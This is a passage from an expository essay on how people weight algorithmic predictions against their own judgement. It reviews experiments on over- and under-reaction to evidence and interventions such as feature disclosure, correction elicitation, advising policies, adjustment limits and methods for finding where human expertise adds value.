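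The best evidence for this explanation comes from workplaces. The merchants at the spare-parts chain changed about 80 per cent of the forecasts for established products without making them more accurate, and the manufacturers' planners changed most of their forecasts. But an adjustment doesn't prove that the person believed she had found an exception. She may have averaged the forecast with her own estimate, or wanted to show that she was doing her job.

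A more serious problem is that this explanation covers only over-adjustment. People also miss real exceptions, which they wouldn't do if they saw exceptions everywhere. The manufacturers' planners did not adjust some forecasts that turned out to be very wrong, and participants in the apartment experiments stayed too close to the formula's price for the two-bathroom apartment.

### Reacting to the signal and neglecting its source

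Another possibility is that people focus on a piece of evidence (the signal) and pay too little attention to how reliable its source (the system) is. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, call this *system neglect*. With an algorithm, the signal is its prediction, and the system is whatever makes that prediction reliable for one product and useless for another. A person who responds mainly to the prediction will move about as far towards a good one as towards a bad one, which is too little in ordinary cases and too much in unusual ones.

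Massey and Wu tested the idea without an algorithm. In their first study, 40 people watched a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. At any point, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

A single ball was stronger evidence in some rounds than in others. In some rounds, 60 per cent of the balls in each urn were its main colour, so drawing a blue ball multiplied the odds of the blue urn by 60/40, or 1.5. In others, the share was 90 per cent, so a blue ball multiplied the odds by 9. The chance of a switch before each draw also varied, from 2 to 20 per cent. Both percentages stayed on the screen throughout, so participants did not have to remember or guess them.

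Massey and Wu then estimated how strongly people had responded to the balls. The last column below converts their estimates into odds.

| Main colour's share of each urn | What a blue ball should multiply the odds by | What people acted as if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | about 2.1 |
| 75% | 3 | about 2.8 |
| 90% | 9 | about 5.5 |

The most informative ball was six times as strong as the least informative one, but people treated it as less than three times as strong. They also responded too little to differences in the chance of a switch. Both tendencies weakened somewhat after the first few rounds but never disappeared, even though participants learned the truth after each round and earned more for better answers. A further study by Massey and Wu suggested that random error in people's answers was not the cause. In a later experiment with 30 people, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational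 substrates for under and overreactions to change* found that the same model described their over- and underreactions well.

System neglect predicts only that people will underreact more to reliable evidence than to unreliable evidence. In the raw data from the first study, the typical participant changed her estimate too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of urn and switching chance. This is good evidence that people under-adhere in ordinary cases, but weak evidence that they over-adhere in exceptional ones, because over-adherence requires them to overreact to poor evidence.

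Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found such overreaction. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it had come from. One deck held more spades and the other more diamonds, sometimes by only a small margin. People underreacted to strong evidence and overreacted to weak evidence, treating the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. They overreacted only when a deck's main suit made up less than 60 per cent of it. Massey and Wu's least informative urns were at 60 per cent, which may be why they saw so little overreaction.

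Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way news should move them but not how far. Someone who had no idea how strong the news was would move by a moderate amount every time. Someone with a rough idea should allow for being wrong by shifting her guess about its strength part of the way towards the middle. In line with this, the pattern was stronger among people whose responses varied more, who had less practice at the task, or who said they were less certain.

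The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as a game went on. The fans adjusted their estimates too much after a basket in the first quarter, which is weak evidence about the result, and too little after one in the last quarter, which is strong evidence. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index similarly moved too much when the outcome was far in the future and too little, or about the right amount, when it was soon to be known.

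Theories of this kind differ in their predictions. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also attribute people's reactions to limited attention and imprecise processing, but they expect overreaction when the environment is complex. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* argues that neglecting one feature of the evidence produces the usual pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to both weak and strong evidence. An algorithm's prediction has many features that a person might neglect, including the training data, the inputs and the case itself.

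The strongest objection is that these tasks leave out the person's own prediction. Someone adjusting a forecast has usually formed a view of the case already, while a participant with a card has no competing opinion to defend. Augenblick and colleagues also assume that people know which way the evidence points. People usually know this with a card, but not always with an algorithm. The radiologists, for example, counted evidence twice and sometimes adjusted their estimates in the wrong direction.

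### A coarse picture of where the algorithm fails

People may also weight predictions badly because they have the wrong idea of which ones to distrust. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call a person's idea of where a system succeeds and fails a *mental model* of its errors. In their experiments, online workers inspected objects on an imaginary production line with advice from an AI system. The system failed on objects with certain features, and the workers had to learn from experience when to accept its advice.

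If the system always failed on one easily described kind of object, people learned to override it for those objects. They found this harder when the failures depended on more features, or when the system failed on such objects only some of the time. Two systems with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ in how useful they are.

The demand algorithm's errors followed a fairly simple pattern, but they grew as feature B moved further from its usual value instead of starting at a clear boundary. People would find it even harder to learn from experience where models trained on defendants over 25 or on long biographies go wrong.

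People use what they have seen a system do to guess where else it will succeed. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a hard algebra problem might expect it to manage simple arithmetic, just as they would expect of a person who solved it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses, using questions from 79 tasks. People saw how one question had been answered and said whether this changed their view of how another would be answered. Their guesses were consistent enough for the researchers to predict them.

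Language models don't always fail where people expect. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to use them for. When people see a model get many things right, they tend to rely on it for a wider range of questions, including some it gets wrong. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail on different questions, but this mechanism doesn't depend on any particular model.

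This explanation predicts that people will rely too much on the algorithm in exceptional cases that resemble its successes, and too little in ordinary cases that resemble its failures. It does not by itself predict that people will give the algorithm nearly the same weight in every case. Someone with detailed but wrong beliefs about where the algorithm works would vary the weight a lot, like Clara, the cinema manager who followed the model on the wrong evening. The weight would be nearly uniform only if those beliefs hardly distinguished ordinary cases from exceptional ones.

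The main evidence against this explanation is that accurate knowledge doesn't always prevent these errors. Massey and Wu's participants could see each urn's reliability on the screen, and the radiologists knew that the AI used the same X-ray as they did, but both groups still misjudged how much weight to give the evidence.

### Sorting cases and weighting them

These explanations mix two skills. *Sorting* is judging whether the algorithm's prediction is likely to be good in a particular case. *Weighting* is deciding how much to rely on the prediction, given that judgement. Bansal and colleagues studied almost only sorting, because their participants either accepted the system's advice or did not. Massey and Wu told participants how reliable the evidence was, so they studied weighting. When someone gives an algorithm nearly the same weight every time, the cause could be poor sorting or poor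 weighting.

If it lies with sorting ordinary products from exceptional ones, near-uniform weights may be sensible. In the same invented example as before, the algorithm misses by 4 or by 75 units, equally often, and the person's own independent errors have a standard deviation of 30. She now has to guess whether each product is ordinary or exceptional, and she is right 70 per cent of the time for both kinds. She knows how often she sorts products wrongly, and these mistakes are unrelated to the size of her own prediction errors.

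Of the products that she calls ordinary, 30 per cent are really exceptional. The algorithm's average squared error on them, and her best weight, are

0.7 × 4² + 0.3 × 75² ≈ 1,699, so best weight = 900 / (900 + 1,699) ≈ 0.35

For the products that she calls exceptional, the same calculation gives

0.3 × 4² + 0.7 × 75² ≈ 3,942, so best weight = 900 / (900 + 3,942) ≈ 0.19

She uses a weight of 0.35 on 70 per cent of the truly ordinary products and 0.19 on the other 30 per cent, an average of 0.30. On the truly exceptional products, she uses 0.35 on 30 per cent and 0.19 on 70 per cent, an average of 0.23. If she sorted the products perfectly, the weights would be 0.98 for ordinary products and 0.14 for exceptional ones.

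She uses different weights for products that look ordinary and products that look unusual, and both are the best available to her. A researcher who saw only the averages, 0.30 and 0.23, might still conclude that she hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of product. She can't give the algorithm a weight much above 0.35 on a product that looks ordinary, because the few she has misjudged would add too much to her error. They account for more than 99 per cent of the algorithm's squared error on the products she calls ordinary.

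The next table repeats the calculation for better and worse sorting. The error is again the square root of the average squared error.

| Products sorted correctly | Average weight, ordinary | Average weight, exceptional | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 26.1 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.23 | 25.7 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 25.0 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 23.6 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 20.5 |
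| 100% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 19.9 |

Sorting cases into ordinary and unusual has to be very accurate before it helps much. Someone who sorts 70 per cent of cases correctly barely does better than someone who guesses, and even at 90 per cent she gets less than half of the possible improvement. If sorting takes effort, a person who can't do it well loses little by giving up and using the same weight for every case.

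Participants in the second demand experiment gave the algorithm a weight of 0.37 on ordinary products and 0.28 on exceptional ones. In this illustration, someone who weighted perfectly and sorted about 73 per cent of products correctly would show a gap of the same size. Both of the participants' weights were higher than that person's would be, but this could be because their own errors were larger than 30. The weights alone therefore can't show that people weighted badly.

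One objection to this defence is that the person in the illustration doesn't use the gap between the algorithm's prediction and her own as a clue. This gap is typically about 30 units for ordinary products and about 81 for exceptional ones. If the errors are normally distributed, she could call a product exceptional whenever the gap was more than 46 units and be right 72 per cent of the time, without looking at the product's features.

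If she used the gap as well as possible, she would give the algorithm a weight of about 0.75 when the two predictions nearly matched and 0.16 when they were 100 units apart. Her weights would average 0.67 on ordinary products and 0.45 on exceptional ones, and her overall error would be about 24. So someone who knows that the algorithm is either very good or very bad would do best to vary its weight with the gap. Near-uniform weights are easier to defend for someone who has not yet discovered this, as may have been true of many participants.

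Outside the laboratory, people may not know how reliable the algorithm is even on average. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report a field experiment run in 2013 and 2014 at the public employment service in Fribourg, Switzerland. Caseworkers predicted how long newly registered job seekers would be out of work, then saw an algorithm's prediction in a random half of cases. The best weight to give the algorithm's prediction depended on how precise the algorithm was compared with the caseworker, but the caseworkers did not know how the two compared.

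The caseworkers could hardly have guessed how poorly the algorithm would perform in use. When its developers tested it, its predictions were off by an average of 58 to 93 days, depending on the group of job seekers. In use, its predictions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own predictions explained 3.3 per cent. The caseworkers' later predictions changed only modestly in response to the algorithm, which looks right in hindsight. However, the researchers collected these later predictions about three months afterwards, when the caseworkers had learned a lot from other sources, and for only 37 per cent of the 3,183 job seekers.

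The experiment also shows that people may not be aiming for accuracy. The service wanted caseworkers to concentrate on people at risk of long unemployment, but those who saw the predictions arranged more early meetings with people who were predicted to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner think that the caseworkers feared blame, because a supervisor who knows that the algorithm predicted a quick success will be less forgiving if the person stays unemployed. A caseworker with that worry may respond to a prediction she doesn't believe, and no account of how people sort or weight evidence would explain this.

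### Experiments that could separate sorting from weighting

The simplest way to separate the two skills is to sort the products for people. An experimenter could give one group no help, tell a second group which kind each product is, and tell a third group both the kind and the algorithm's typical error for that kind. Everyone would make a prediction before and after seeing the algorithm's. If correct labels alone brought the weight people gave the algorithm's prediction close to the best weight, the problem would have been sorting. If labels helped only when people also knew the typical errors, they would have lacked knowledge of the algorithm's reliability. Any remaining shortfall in the third group would reflect poor weighting.

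Researchers have tested parts of this. DiSorbo and colleagues showed people warnings and endorsements that partly sorted the unusual cases from the ordinary ones. This brought people's predictions much closer to the best ones, which suggests that sorting is a large part of the problem. But the messages did not tell people how wrong the algorithm was likely to be, so the remaining error could come from poor weighting or from not knowing how large the algorithm's errors were.

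In one condition of the study by Rastogi and colleagues, workers were also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. According to Collins, overall performance was about the same as in the other conditions. However, the workers gave yes-or-no answers and made no initial predictions, so the study couldn't measure how much weight they gave the advice. The AI's confidence is also not the same as its accuracy, particularly after the researchers had withheld three useful facts from it.

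Another approach would be to let participants sort the cases themselves and record their judgments. Before each final prediction, they would state the probability that the algorithm was badly wrong. The experimenter could then check how often they were right and calculate the best weight for each stated probability. The person in the illustration would pass this test with weights of 0.35 and 0.19, while someone who sorted equally well but used 0.27 every time would fail.

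An experimenter could also fix the quality of the sorting by giving participants labels that were right 70 per cent of the time and telling them so. Everyone would then have the same information about which cases were unusual, and the experimenter would know the best weights in advance. None of the experiments with algorithms described here did this or compared people's weights with the best ones for their own sorting. The closest test of weighting alone is Massey and Wu's, in which people knew exactly how informative each ball was but responded too little to the difference.

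## Ways to help people adjust case by case

A person can become more accurate without getting any better at telling ordinary cases from exceptional ones. In the invented demand example, the algorithm's typical error is 4 units on ordinary products and 75 on exceptional ones, while the person's is 30 on both. Suppose one product in a hundred is exceptional and she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3 for every product. If a training course persuades her to use 0.9 for every product instead, her overall error falls from about 21 units to 8, but her error on the exceptional products rises from 31 to 68.

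According to *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), an intervention can raise accuracy by making people follow an AI more often, without making them better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. That may be enough for a company if exceptional cases are rare and mistakes in them cost little. But an intervention helps people adjust case by case only if it widens the gap between the weight they give the AI's recommendations in ordinary cases and the weight they give them in exceptional ones.

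### Telling people what the algorithm uses

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran a second demand experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, with 521 participants and the same basic design as the first. They told some participants that the algorithm used only feature A, but did not explain how it turned A into a prediction.

| | Weight, ordinary products | Weight, exceptional products | Gap | Average of the two |
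|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Told that the algorithm used only A | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

People relied on the algorithm more where it was good and less where it was bad, which tripled the gap in reliance between these cases. Their average reliance hardly changed, and their prediction error fell by 25 per cent.

Telling people the size of the algorithm's training set did not help them discriminate in this way. Knowing the size might lead people to trust the algorithm more in general, but it gives them no reason to trust the algorithm more for one product than for another, because the size is the same for every product.

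Error fell more than one would expect from the weights alone. In the invented example, moving from 0.37 and 0.28 to 0.45 and 0.18 reduces the overall error only from about 25 to 23, or 8 per cent. The example's numbers may be wrong for these participants. Another likely reason is that cutting the weights off at 0 and 1 hides part of the improvement. When participants described how they had made their predictions, those who knew about feature A talked less about averaging and more about adjusting, which often takes people outside the range between the two predictions.

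A list of features was especially useful here because the algorithm lacked only one piece of information, and participants could see what it was. The list would have helped less with the eight-feature apartment formula, which used everything shown on the screen. The radiologists knew what their AI used but still double-counted evidence. At the child welfare hotline, a list could have misled the call workers because it would have included records that had reached the tool as zeros.

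This is consistent with the apartment experiments, where everyone with a model could see which features it used, but only some groups also saw the arithmetic. Knowing what goes into a prediction can help people find what is missing from it, and they may not need to see the arithmetic to do so.

### Asking only for the correction

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to move people away from averaging altogether. They encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, and error fell by 34 per cent. Error fell by less in the second experiment, but comparing results across experiments is an uncertain guide to which remedy works better.

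With the method in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, the person gives only a correction based on her private information instead of making the final prediction. Software can then calculate how much of the correction to use. This keeps her errors in reading feature A out of the result and largely removes the need to choose a different weight for each case.

Take the person whose typical error of 30 units combines an error of 24 in reading A with one of 18 in reading B. Assume for simplicity that the algorithm's whole error comes from ignoring B, and that ordinary and exceptional products are equally common. If her stated correction equals the true effect of B plus an independent error, the share of it that the software should apply is

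best share = (effect of B)² / [(effect of B)² + (error in her correction)²]

The average squared effect over both kinds of product is 2,820.5, so the best single share is 2,820.5 / (2,820.5 + 18²), or about 0.90. The table compares the results of using this share with the results when the software receives her direct forecast.

| What the person gives the software | Error, ordinary products | Error, exceptional products | Error, all products |
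|---|---|---|---|
| A direct forecast, one weight for all products | 23 | 29 | 26 |
| A direct forecast, the best weight for each kind | 4 | 28 | 20 |
| A correction, one share for all products | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Using the same share of every correction works better than weighting her direct forecasts, even if those weights are chosen perfectly. The corrections already reflect the differences between the products, since they are usually small when B is near normal and large otherwise.

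Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method in controlled tasks where they chose which information was private. A planner would have to know what her software already includes, or the method could count a promotion twice.

When exceptions are rare, most of the corrections the software receives are her random errors about ordinary products. If only one product in a hundred is exceptional, the best single share falls from 0.90 to 0.18, and the typical error on exceptional products rises from 18 units to 61. If she answers "no change" whenever B is close to normal, the software can use almost all of the corrections that remain. Asking for a correction therefore works best with people willing to leave most predictions alone, unlike the planners at the manufacturing companies.

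### Showing the prediction only when it is likely to help

Software could also decide in each case whether to show a person the algorithm's prediction. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with predictions of whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In data from an earlier experiment, where people made a prediction and then always saw the algorithm's, they had found that the person's first prediction was closer to the truth than the algorithm's in 36 per cent of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final prediction worse.

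Noti and Chen's system combines an ordinary risk model, trained on 47,141 defendants, with what they call an advising policy. The policy takes as input the defendant's description, the risk model's prediction and the initial prediction of the person using the system. It shows that person the risk model's prediction only if it is probably more accurate than their own. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in a previous study.

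They then asked 1,096 online workers to judge 50 defendants each, rating each one's risk from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The workers were in five groups, which differed only in when they saw the risk model's prediction. One group never saw it, and another always saw it after making an initial prediction. A third saw it at random times, and a fourth saw it according to the trained policy. The fifth saw it exactly when it was better than the worker's own prediction, which the experimenters determined from the defendants' real outcomes.

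The table's accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error, with risks written as numbers between 0 and 1. Higher scores are better. The timing is right if people see the prediction when it is more accurate than their own and do not see it otherwise.

| When people saw the prediction | Participants | Timing right | Accuracy score | Weight on the prediction when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 52.5% | 0.719 | |
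| Always | 220 | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random | 200 | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the policy chose | 218 | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when it was better | 200 | 100% | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The risk model alone scored about 0.80. The policy's group was significantly more accurate than the groups that always, never or randomly saw the prediction, but by this measure it did not match the model.

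The policy concentrated people's reliance on the model in fewer cases but barely changed the overall amount. It showed the prediction in 37 per cent of cases, and people gave it an average weight of 0.81 in those. They could give it no weight in the rest, so the average over all cases was roughly 0.30, almost the same as the 0.32 in the group that always saw the prediction.

Within the group that saw the prediction at random times, people who happened to see it less often also tended to give it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect*. People may get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it, though the experiment can't establish the reason. The random group still scored lower than the group that always saw the prediction, so scarcity by itself did not make people more accurate.

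It is less clear that the policy identified cases in which the model's prediction was based on better information than the person's. Noti and Chen judged which prediction was better by comparing both with what the defendant did. Suppose the person predicts a 50 per cent chance that a defendant will break the terms of his release, and the model predicts 30 per cent. The model's prediction is closer if he keeps to the terms, and the person's is closer if he breaks them. So when the two predictions differ, predicting which is better amounts to predicting whether the defendant will break the terms.

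About seven in ten defendants in the data kept to the terms of their release. A crude policy that showed the model's prediction whenever it was lower than the person's would have had the right timing for all of these defendants, without using any other information about them. The trained policy's timing was right 74.1 per cent of the time, which is not much better. Its effect on people's mistakes also suggests that it worked partly by lowering their predictions. If a risk above 30 per cent counts as high, people in the policy's group wrongly rated 23 per cent of the law-abiding defendants as high-risk, compared with 38 per cent in the group that always saw the prediction. But they missed 51 per cent of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42 per cent in the other group.

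As a baseline, someone who ignored the descriptions and answered 30 per cent for every defendant would have scored about 0.78 or 0.79, matching the policy's group. Noti and Chen also report average errors without squaring them. By that measure, the policy's group was off by 38 points and the risk model by 40. But a person who answered 0 for every defendant would have been off by only about 30 to 33 points, so the measure rewards extreme answers more than good judgement.

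The fifth group's score of 0.825, which Noti and Chen take as a sign of how much a better policy could achieve, is an upper limit that no real system could reach. The experimenters could choose the right moments only because they knew what each defendant had gone on to do, and some of that was surely due to chance.

A policy of this kind would also work poorly for a broken leg. Suppose Meehl's formula gives the man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema, and an observer who has seen the cast says 0. The policy has no information about the cast, only an initial prediction that is far from the formula's. It would probably show her the formula's prediction, since people who disagree that much with a good formula are usually wrong. She could ignore it, but participants who saw predictions only occasionally moved their own about four-fifths of the way towards them.

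One benefit of the policy doesn't depend on its timing. The risk model never predicted a risk of 0, and people who always saw its predictions almost stopped predicting 0 themselves. People who got no advice predicted 0 in 10.5 per cent of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. People in the policy's group still predicted 0 in 11 per cent of cases. Seeing an algorithm's prediction every time may gradually make a person's initial predictions resemble it, which would leave her with less to contribute.

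McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also treat the choice of recommendations as a design problem. They use an online hiring simulation to compare algorithms that choose recommendations based on how people will respond to them. They also derive versions that perform as well as possible in the worst case and can learn from limited data. Learning from limited data matters because few employers have thousands of records of what their staff would have decided without help.

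### Limiting the size or number of changes

A simpler approach is to let people change every prediction, but only slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey proposed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), mainly as a way to get people to use algorithms at all. In their earlier research, people generally thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently but humans were better at spotting exceptions. People might therefore accept an algorithm more readily if they could step in when it seemed wrong.

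In the first study, 288 participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They knew that a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student as they had, and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and differed in what changes they could make to the model's forecasts if they chose them.

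| Permitted changes | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 10.6 percentiles |

The last figure is an average over the ten forecasts that each person could change. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. They changed them by 8.2 percentiles on average. All three groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not, largely because people who rejected the model made much larger errors. In a later study, people were just as willing to use the model when changes were very tightly limited as when the limit was looser. Another study found that limited changes led to better performance over time than unlimited ones.

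These gains come from more people using the model, which is a change in average reliance. The effect of a limit on individual cases is less favourable. If a person may move a prediction by at most some fixed amount, the weight on the algorithm cannot fall below

lowest possible weight = 1 − limit / distance between the two predictions

If people can adjust the algorithm's prediction by at most 10 units, a person who disagrees with it by 20 has to give the algorithm a weight of at least 0.5. If she disagrees by 100, the weight has to be at least 0.9. The limit therefore forces her to defer most when she disagrees most, which tends to be in exceptional cases.

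Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common those cases are. In the earlier example, a person gives the algorithm a weight of 0.3 on every product. Suppose her employer limits each change to 10 units. The figures are based on the assumption that all errors follow a normal distribution.

| | Error, ordinary products | Error, exceptional products | Overall, 1 in 100 exceptional | Overall, 1 in 2 exceptional |
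|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 | 31 | 21 | 26 |
| Changes of up to 10 units | 9 | 68 | 11 | 48 |

The limit more than halves her error on ordinary products but more than doubles it on exceptional ones. In this example, the limit reduces her total error if fewer than about one product in eleven is exceptional. Her errors on exceptional products would still be large, so an employer would have to care mainly about total error, not the worst mistakes, to prefer the limit.

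Limiting the number of changes could suit exceptional cases better than limiting their size. A planner who may change only two forecasts in 20 can still correct each of them fully, but must choose the two that most need it. This would discourage her from raising every forecast slightly after a good week. The limit would help only if the cases she felt surest about were more often real exceptions than the rest, and it would fail in a month with five promotions because she couldn't adjust for them all.

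Dietvorst and colleagues, however, suggest that limiting the size of changes may be better than limiting their number, because people who could make ten changes of any size departed further from the model. That makes sense for their task, in which participants had no private information and so had little reason to make large changes. The experiment also barely tested whether limiting the number of changes makes people selective. Participants could change half of the 20 predictions, and only 39 per cent of those who chose the model on these terms used all ten changes.

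### Finding the cases where a person adds something

To set such limits, or to decide which predictions people should see, employers need to know where human judgement is useful. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to find this out from past cases.

To illustrate their idea, suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, and a doctor who has examined both correctly says that only one has a partly collapsed lung. An algorithm that uses only the X-ray couldn't tell the patients apart. If the doctor does better than chance over many such pairs, she must know something the images don't show, and an algorithm could benefit from her opinion even if it is more accurate than she is overall.

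Real X-rays are never identical, so Alur and colleagues look instead for groups of patients who are the same as far as a chosen family of models can tell. The family might be all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain design. A group S is *indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the family,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the data the models use, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Cov is the covariance, which is close to zero when two quantities have no linear relationship. Within such a group, no model in the family gives noticeably higher predictions to the patients who turn out to be ill. The models may still be very good at telling one group from another.

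The method then has three steps:

1. Divide all the patients into indistinguishable groups, which an existing algorithm can do for many families of models.
2. In each group, use past cases to fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the doctor's prediction alone.
3. For a new patient, find the right group and put the doctor's prediction into that group's formula.

The formula weights the doctor's predictions in each group by how useful they have been there, so the doctor doesn't have to choose the weight. If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes in a group, the formula gives them no weight and returns the group's average.

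An invented example shows how much the method can improve predictions. In a group of 100 patients, 40 have a collapsed lung. Since the models can't tell these patients apart, their best prediction is a probability of 40 per cent for each, which gives an average squared error of 0.24. The doctor says that 40 of the patients have the condition, and she is right about 30 of them. Of the 60 she says are healthy, 10 have it. The formula would give a probability of 75 per cent when she says yes and about 17 per cent when she says no. Its average squared error is about 0.158, which is 0.082 lower.

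Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any model in the family is always at least

4 × (covariance of the doctor's predictions with the outcomes)² − 2α

In the example, α is 0 and the covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.14, so the guaranteed gain is 0.078, slightly less than the actual gain. The factor of 4 comes from the fact that predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most one quarter. The result applies to both simple and complicated models if they belong to the chosen family.

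When Alur and colleagues tried the method on diagnoses of collapsed lungs, human readers were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. But their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. Human judgement also added a lot when several models agreed. Models with similar training data tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a person has nothing to add.

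A positive result may mean that the person has private information, or that she uses the same data in a way that no model in the chosen family can. If the family contains only linear formulas, a better model might learn to do what she does, and her advantage would disappear. The method also needs the outcomes of past cases, so selective labels would be a problem at the hotline.

Rare exceptions remain difficult even here. Imagine 1,000 men for whom Meehl's formula gives the same prediction. Five have broken legs and stay at home, and 90 per cent of the rest go to the cinema. The observer gives the five a probability of 0. For the other 995, she says 80 or 100 per cent more or less at random. Because most of the variation in her predictions is noise, a straight-line formula fitted to them would give them a weight of about 0.29. It would still predict a 64 per cent chance that a man with a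 broken leg goes.

Alur and colleagues' approach also allows formulas that are not straight lines. Such a formula could treat the observer's zeros differently from her choice between 80 and 100, although there would be only five cases to fit it to. The approach can also use written notes instead of a number. A note about a plaster cast explains why the prediction is 0, and software trained on notes about other injuries might be able to use it the first time a broken leg appears.
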